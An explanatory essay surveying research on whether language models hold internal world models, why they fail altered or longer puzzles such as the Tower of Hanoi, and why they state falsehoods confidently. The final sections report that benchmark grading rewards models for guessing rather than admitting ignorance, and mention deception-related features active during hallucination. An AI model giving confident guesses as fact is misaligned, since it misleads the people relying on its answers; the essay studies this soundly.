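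The same gap appeared in GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but scored 0.21 when Vafa and colleagues tested whether it accepted the same continuations after equivalent sets of clues.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the taxi network trained on random wanderings. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. For 89.2% of the legal moves they tested, a probe could identify the next intersection. The network also used this information. When they edited its activations to move the taxi to another intersection, it usually chose the correct turn from there.

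The network made illegal turns mainly because it confused one intersection with another. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network may respond to the wrong one and pick a turn that is legal only there. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. When the researchers artificially strengthened the right signal, the share of rides with an illegal turn in that test fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. This solved only part of the problem, since success in the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

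A tourist with a perfect map who has lost her place will also try to turn into streets that aren't there. The impossible street map was therefore poor evidence that this network lacked an internal model of the streets, and the network did have one.

The reply does not hold for the network trained on shortest routes. Using the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of its intersections. It performed almost perfectly on ordinary routes but completed none of the rides in their detour test, while the network with the map was far more robust when conditions changed. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games kept playing legally after forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

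One would expect this result if reliability in new conditions depends on an internal model. But training on random routes also gave the taxi network direct practice with unusual ones, so the map may not fully explain the result.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

A network can also have a good model that is the wrong one for a new task. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

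To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on examples of the forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one law.

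They also asked networks trained on Othello to reproduce the board. The networks' boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one, as if the networks had recovered only "enough of" the board to choose a move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the network's failure on orbits to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, and its representation of space was still distorted after training. This distortion prevented it from learning the gravitational force, which depends on distance.

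Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. A network given 100 positions at a time learned Kepler's approach. A probe could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the forces less well, at about 0.9. A network given only the two latest positions, which are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, represented the forces almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999.

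The network that fitted ellipses was better at predicting positions far ahead, because its method is less sensitive to noise. So it had a world model, one more useful for its training task than Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces would work in situations unlike the training data. That seems plausible, since a planet pulled by two stars does not generally follow an ellipse. A team steering a spacecraft past several moons would also need to calculate the forces.

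## What failures on altered and longer problems show

Researchers could look inside the small networks that predicted taxi routes and orbits, but most people who judge a commercial language model have only its answers. They reason from its mistakes back to the process behind them, as a teacher does with a pupil. Suppose a girl writes that 52 − 38 = 26, when the answer is 14. She may be tired, or she may believe that she should always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger. If she then writes 71 − 46 = 35 and 83 − 57 = 34 but gets 58 − 32 right, the wrong rule is by far the better explanation, because it predicts exactly these answers and tiredness doesn't.

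An error is diagnostic when one process would produce it much more often than the alternatives. If a pupil who has learned a wrong rule always gives a particular wrong answer, and a tired pupil who knows the right rule gives it one time in ten, each such answer favours the wrong rule by 10 to 1, and three independent ones favour it by 1,000 to 1. An error that every candidate process would produce equally often doesn't help to distinguish them, however silly it looks. Inferring from a model's errors that it doesn't understand therefore requires a pattern that a system that understands but sometimes slips would be unlikely to show.

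### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with one student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities.

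According to Millière and Rathkopf, when researchers who study language models ask whether a score is misleading, they consider almost exclusively the possibility that a model scored well by using a trick. They take a low score as proof that the ability is missing. Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of bias, though they think it comes from a reasonable wish not to credit models with human abilities on thin evidence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related habit, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", of comparing a machine to an imaginary human who never makes mistakes.

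The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose scores can depend on the format of the prompt, how the text divides into tokens, and limits on answer length. For example, a false-belief test asks what someone with out-of-date information will do. A network with no post-training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

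The distinction between ability and performance is easy to abuse, because a model's defender can dismiss any failure as a matter of performance. To guard against this, the defender has to name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed once it is removed, as a tired pupil should after a night's sleep. The distinction is also of little use to customers, since an airline that wants a reliable chatbot gains nothing from an ability that never shows under the conditions of use.

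### Likely answers and irrelevant details

*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, tested whether training to predict the next word leaves traces in a language model's errors. If it does, a model should do better when a task or its answer is common in ordinary text, even where frequency has no bearing on what is correct. One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The same procedure works for every shift and message, but GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. It also did better when the hidden message was a likely sentence than when it was an unlikely one.

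Someone who only counted letters would have no reason to do worse on an odd message, so the errors suggest that guesses about probable text affect the answer. People also guess this way when they read bad handwriting. In 2024 the same group reported that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was much better than earlier models at the rare versions of tasks but still did better when the answer was likely.

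*GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned the word problems in a popular test of school arithmetic into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one version to the next and generally fell when the numbers changed, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals. The researchers also added irrelevant details to some problems. When they added that five of the kiwis a man had picked were smaller than average, many models subtracted those five from the total.

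That mistake shows a habit of using every number in the problem. The habit works well on school exercises, which rarely include unnecessary numbers, and many children have it too. The error is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than of anything unique to machines. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the reported failure rates describe older models.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

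Examiners can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake whenever they write one. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can recognise a haiku. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is also true of language models.

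They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which the following holds for every interpretation f that a human might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its f differs from f*. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

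Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27% of examples and failed 40% of the tasks that required writing or editing one. The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

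A model might apply a concept wrongly because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To separate these, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify it in a fresh conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in 2% or less. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 often applied concepts wrongly, misclassifying 23% of the examples in the main test and failing 52% of the editing tasks.

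This is the gap between explaining and doing that *Comprehension Without Competence* predicts will result from next-token training. The main weakness of the potemkin study is that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who could give the definition would not make such mistakes. Their argument is convincing for rhymes, but less so for the psychology questions, in which models had to find biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in a post like that.

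The researchers also tried a stricter test, crediting a model with understanding a concept only if it defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, which a model that is right 90% of the time would meet only 35% of the time. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates can't be assumed to apply to current ones.

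### Additions disguised as questions

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models simple additions in an invented notation. Each prompt contained a table that matched digits and operators to new symbols, followed by a sum written in those symbols. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. The sum 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The prompt told the model to perform the calculation, so the correct response was 40896, not Paris.

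The researchers used the same five additions throughout and changed only the symbols. Each model attempted each addition ten times at every level, with these shares of correct sums:

| What the symbols spell out | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unconnected words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
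| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

Accuracy falls from the top row of the table to the bottom, which suggests that the meaning of the words interfered with the addition. Weak arithmetic would have lowered every row by about the same amount, since the sums never changed, and trouble with unfamiliar symbols would have been worst in the top row. GPT-4o always recognised that it had to add, but it added less accurately when the symbols formed a question. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have identical figures in four of the five rows, which De Leeuw and colleagues don't explain and which may be a mistake in their table.

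They conclude that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning. The results for o1 are hard to reconcile with that. It made no errors in the first four rows and only three in the last, where it answered the question instead of the sum. People show a similar weakness. When asked to name the ink colour of the printed word "red", they take longer if the ink is blue, and occasionally say "red". We don't conclude from this that they can't tell colours apart. Reading is so habitual that it competes with the task, and similar competition would explain why models that could do the sums with meaningless letters failed with words. This explanation also fits Beckmann and Queloz's picture of many mechanisms running in parallel, in which another mechanism can override the right one.

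De Leeuw and colleagues report one answer from a newer model, OpenAI's o3. It correctly identified the task as adding 34825 and 6071 but answered 9496, and the published summary of its reasoning mentioned Paris. One answer shows that the error could still happen, but not how often.

### Colour codes and half-learned rules

Beger and colleagues found shortcuts in o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by examining the rules that the models stated for each grid puzzle. The shortcuts were far more common in some kinds of puzzle than in others. When the intended concept was one shape lying on top of another, 71% of the valid rules that models gave for puzzles in text form were unintended. Few of the unintended rules mentioned depth, and most relied on features such as how densely the cells were filled.

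The models did not use their shortcuts consistently, though. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) on all three runs in only about 55% of cases. It would therefore be misleading to say that a model "solves this puzzle by a shortcut", because it may not do so on another run.

A more direct way to detect a shortcut is to remove the feature it depends on. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on the puzzle sets ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, replacing the digits that normally represent colours with symbols such as "&" and "@". The solutions don't depend on which characters represent the colours, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%.

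Beger and colleagues suspect that training on such puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. But the model may also find rows of punctuation marks harder to read, because they divide into tokens differently, and the lower accuracy would then reflect a limit of format. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help to decide between these explanations, because it would disrupt anything the model had learned about particular codes while leaving the text just as easy to read. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so the familiar digits explain only a minority of its successes there. Newer models score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 in the usual format, but those scores don't show how well they would do with symbols.

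If a puzzle has only one test grid, a model can solve it with a rule that fails on other grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this type, and gave each of 1,600 puzzles ten test grids. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

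A model that either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or found nothing would solve all ten grids in 63% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63% chance on every grid would solve all ten in about 1%. Qwen falls between these extremes, with a mixture of right and wrong grids in 70% of the puzzles. Rules that are nearly right but fail on some arrangements of shapes would produce this mixture, but so would slips in writing out a correct grid. At least one of the models solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles, so unsolvable puzzles are not the main cause of the mixed results.

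Some of the failures may come from having too few examples. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small network on the puzzles themselves. It fully solved 2% of them with three worked examples of each and 58% with 24. Extra examples eliminate many of the wrong rules that fit the first three, whether the solver is a network or a person.

The researchers then looked at Qwen's internal activations after it had read the examples. Activations for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing a shape, were closer together than those for puzzles with different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for how similar the grids looked barely changed this. Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to produce its answers, but the result is a reason to doubt that its inconsistent scores reflect a total absence of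 abstraction.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument of this kind is about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

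In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. They chose puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. Each model made 25 attempts at every size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero, which happened at around eight disks or soon after in the Tower of Hanoi. Close to that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

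Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment for which he gives most of the credit to Anthropic's Claude Opus. He made three main objections:

- **Length.** At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. Some stopped early and said that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
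- **Impossible puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had counted these cases as failures.
- **Form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the same kind of model nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He admits that he ran only a few trials.

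The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version of their paper, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the models had already failed at river crossings with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The length limit doesn't explain the main result either, because the moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models wrongly estimate how much room they have. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models went wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first bad move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

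Lawsen's success with programs shows that the models could state the procedure. But programming courses have used this puzzle for decades, and the solution appears in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce the program without being able to follow it. Mancoridis and colleagues found the same gap between stating a definition and using it. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by citing Searle's Chinese room. The comparison fits their argument poorly, because the room answers as well as a native speaker, while their evidence consists entirely of mistakes.

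Others suggested that the models failed through bad luck, since random sampling gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took the most probable token. It then failed completely at eight disks. With random sampling it had solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine, so the randomness had helped slightly.

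A steady rate of slips doesn't fit the results either. If a model averaged one bad move in 40, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that size almost every time. Most tellingly, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for ten, so a model that applied one procedure would get at least as far with 12 disks as with ten.

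Two main explanations remain. Claude may have lacked a general procedure that it could carry out at every problem size, or it may have had one but stopped working carefully when it predicted a long answer. The shorter chains of thought near the collapse fit the second explanation quite well.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tried to remove the need for long answers in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then starting a new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks on. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. These results count against the idea that the length of the answers was the only cause of failure. The study tested only one model,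 with only ten trials per setting.

On the river crossing, the same researchers got the opposite result when they tested only solvable cases. Gemini reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair case can be solved with a simple pattern in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the group repeats this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. So the model could write out nearly 200 correct moves that followed a simple pattern, but not the 255 moves of an eight-disk tower, whose pattern is harder to keep track of. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle was for the model.

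*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoided the length objection by sizing every puzzle to fit within each model's token limit. For models that can write 32,000 tokens, its Tower of Hanoi puzzles had at most eight disks. Across 101 models, accuracy still fell sharply on harder kinds of problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group, which includes the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and similar puzzles. GPT-5's overall accuracy dropped by 17% when it had no tools. Models of that generation clearly had difficulties that a higher token limit would not have fixed, though tools made up for some of them.

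In July 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.5 and later models "do not suffer from this issue". The article describes no test supporting this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the Apple results. He works for the company that makes the models, but his claim is plausible because OpenAI's unit distance proof is a long, exact argument. Other researchers have got a language model to complete a version of the puzzle with more than a million moves by dividing up the work and checking it. Kambhampati, who thinks reasoning models mostly retrieve solutions approximately, accepts that newer ones get further but doubts that they have usually learned the algorithm.

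Comparing the towers of 10 and 12 disks can test that doubt. A model that has learned the algorithm should make the same opening moves in both, equally well. A model that can merely solve larger towers than before should fail again at some larger size, well before it runs out of room for its answer, and its first mistakes should again come earlier on some bigger towers than on smaller ones.

### What a fading failure implies

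Shortcuts best explain the errors where an alteration leaves the required procedure unchanged but accuracy still drops as the material becomes less familiar or more distracting. The ciphers and the disguised additions show this pattern, and the recoded grids probably do too. A limit of format or length is the better explanation where the model succeeds when asked in another way, as with towers too tall to write out and the grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues presented as images. On those puzzles, models often stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. The collapse at eight disks fits neither explanation well. It looks more like a failure to carry out a known procedure consistently, which is a weakness in a system that has to follow a refund policy through many steps.

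The claim that language models inherently lack something is much stronger than any of these. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of the field, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) class some failures as fundamental, meaning that they usually stem from the design of the models and affect many tasks. They put weak abstract reasoning in this class and trace it partly to training models to predict the next token. They also point out that some mistakes occur because models reproduce human biases. Such errors can't show that models lack something people have.

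If a failure follows from next-token training or from the design of the network, every model with the same training and design should share it. If a later model of the same kind avoids the failure, then that particular failure isn't inherent in the training or design. Reasoning about other people's beliefs is a partial example. According to Song and colleagues, GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests of it, while GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of them but can still fail when someone changes a small detail. Someone who thinks the failure is inherent can reply that the tests were in the newer models' training data, or that software outside the model solved the problems. Researchers can check both replies by altering the problems in ways nobody has published and by testing the models without outside software.

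Later success doesn't show that the earlier diagnosis was mistaken. The girl who learns in May to borrow from the next column did have the wrong rule in March. Her progress disproves only the claim that she could never learn. Similarly, Bubeck could be right about GPT-5.5, and Shojaee and colleagues could be right that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no procedure it could apply at every size.

Even a system that solved 99% of all puzzles would fail a hundred in every ten thousand, and people would share the most striking failures. Both sides should therefore expect sceptics to keep finding puzzles that the newest model gets wrong. A sceptic would have much better evidence if they predicted which alterations would defeat next year's models, explained why those and not others, and turned out to be right.

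## Why models state false things with confidence

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model could in principle work out the moves of the Tower of Hanoi from the rules, but it has no way to work out a stranger's birthday. It could still have said that it didn't know, as the prompt had invited it to do. Some philosophers think it named a date anyway because language models are indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues blame training and testing that reward guessing. Researchers who have looked inside models have found a signal that tracks whether a name is familiar, and that is sometimes wrong. These explanations can all be partly right, but they imply different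 results if developers reward a model for saying "I don't know".

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. A bullshitter, such as a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable, doesn't care whether what he says is true. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it happens to be true. Their basic argument runs roughly as follows:

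1. Claims that come from a source with no concern for their truth are bullshit.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth.
4. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text.
5. Either way, ChatGPT has no concern for truth, so its claims are bullshit.

Hicks and his colleagues anticipate the objection to the third step that a rock has no intentions either, yet it doesn't bullshit. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims. But a digital thermometer that displays "Outside temperature: 4 °C" does that too, and it may never be wrong. If bullshit only requires a lack of intentions, a perfectly reliable machine can produce it, so the label doesn't explain why a model gets a birthday wrong. Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't explain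 such errors either.

The fourth step could explain errors. If designers care only about how convincing the text is, the model will be accurate only to the extent that accuracy helps it sound human. The three philosophers accept that such a model could still be more accurate than chance, since people say more true things than false ones. Their premise is fairly accurate for a network trained only to predict text, but developers now also reward correct answers in post-training.

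Hicks and his colleagues also suggest a stronger conclusion, more tentatively, that ChatGPT misleads people about what it is doing by passing itself off as a speaker with beliefs. To argue that it might intend this, they compare its training to artificial selection, which they say can give a system something like goals. They would then find it hard to dismiss rewards for correct answers, because by the same reasoning, selecting for correct answers should give a model something like the goal of being correct.

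They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model has misperceived something and that the false statement comes from a malfunction. In their view, the same process produces the model's true and false statements. Researchers can check this claim by studying how the model works.

### What training and grading reward

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, first consider a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. They prove that it should produce falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true.

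The proof relies on a link between producing statements and judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the same source as the training text and half of them random plausible falsehoods. A base model can sort the pile. Let E be the number of plausible falsehoods. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Then

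rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share of the pile missorted) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the training source with the model's own output. It is the difference between the shares of each that lie above the threshold.

The sorter can fail by accepting falsehoods. If it accepts a tenth of them, they make up more than a tenth of the model's output, because each has a probability above 1/E. The sorter can also fail by rejecting truths. If a tenth of the source text falls below the threshold, about a tenth of the model's output must too, because training has matched the two. Most of that tenth is false, since true statements are few and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E. If the sorter makes both errors at these rates, it gets a tenth of the pile wrong, and the model writes falsehoods about a fifth of the time.

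No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model cannot tell which of 365 dates is right for someone it has never read about. It could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but documents that mention a birthday usually give the date, so a model that did this would be bad at predicting text.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model lacks using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has recorded only once. The chance that the next bird will be a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may remember the birthdays that appeared once, but their share indicates how many others never appeared.

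The exact theorem subtracts some allowances for chance. With a δ of zero, the 20% becomes about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. The theorem also applies only to arbitrary facts. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents repeat it.

Models make some confident errors even when they aren't missing any facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one.

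Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer that contains a falsehood.

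They propose that tests announce a confidence threshold, t, and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so someone who is 60% sure should decline and someone who is 80% sure should answer:

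| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

Some university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that the best-known AI benchmarks do the same and also state the confidence threshold in their instructions. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, whereas with a hidden threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher can depend on where the threshold is set. They argue that a separate test for hallucination would do much less, because a model that honestly declined to answer would still score worse on all the other tests. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes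 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, makes a similar case from his schooldays. He guessed on multiple-choice questions but never wrote "John Smith" when he didn't know who had negotiated a treaty, even though the name had perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. He thinks most people hold back from such guesses because a wrong one would be embarrassing. A model feels no embarrassment, so it guesses whenever training has rewarded guessing. He is more interested in why models ever decline to answer, and he credits post-training for that.

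Alexander's exam analogy fits right-or-wrong grading better than it fits text prediction. He says that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, but the log loss does punish a model that puts nearly all its probability on "Smith" when the next word is "Jones". A base model does best by spreading its probability over surnames according to how common they are, which fairly expresses its uncertainty. The false statement appears when a program draws one of those names at random and prints it as if it were fact.

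Alexander mainly argues against the view that hallucinations are so unlike human mistakes that they prove a model is blindly matching patterns. He seems right about this. A student who understands the exam will guess, and so will a system that understands nothing but has learned that guessing is rewarded. A guess is therefore not evidence that a model understands or that it doesn't.

He goes further and says the model "knows what it's doing", because researchers have seen deception-related features activate while it hallucinates. Experiments on how models handle familiar and unfamiliar names support a weaker claim.

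### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such a signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then looked for internal features that were active almost exclusively for one group, and found some for each. The "unknown" feature responded to invented variants such as the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" feature responded to the real titles.

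To find out whether the features affected the answers, they changed them artificially in the smaller model:

- **Forcing a refusal.** The model normally refused only some questions about unknown entities. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, it refused nearly all of them. It also declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James came from.
- **Forcing an invention.** Asked about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the model said that it lacked the information. With the "known" feature strengthened, it replied that he was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.
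- **Removing the signal.** When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, it refused far less often.

The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On average, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, so the Wilson Brown example is more striking than most.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features also affected the chat model. The network had therefore learned to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones before anyone trained it to decline to answer. That makes sense for a text predictor, since a biography of a famous player continues differently from one of an obscure player. Post-training appears to have connected this existing signal to declining. The researchers also found that the "unknown" feature weakens the parts of the network that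 normally fetch facts about a name.

Anthropic's researchers described a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method that traces which internal features influence which others. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. If someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name strengthens these features. Sport-related features push the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model responds with an apology. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the famous name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

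Here too, the researchers could make the model invent an answer. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing those features on the question about Jordan sometimes led it to express uncertainty.

The mechanism goes wrong when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which was enough to keep the model from declining to answer. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

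This circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

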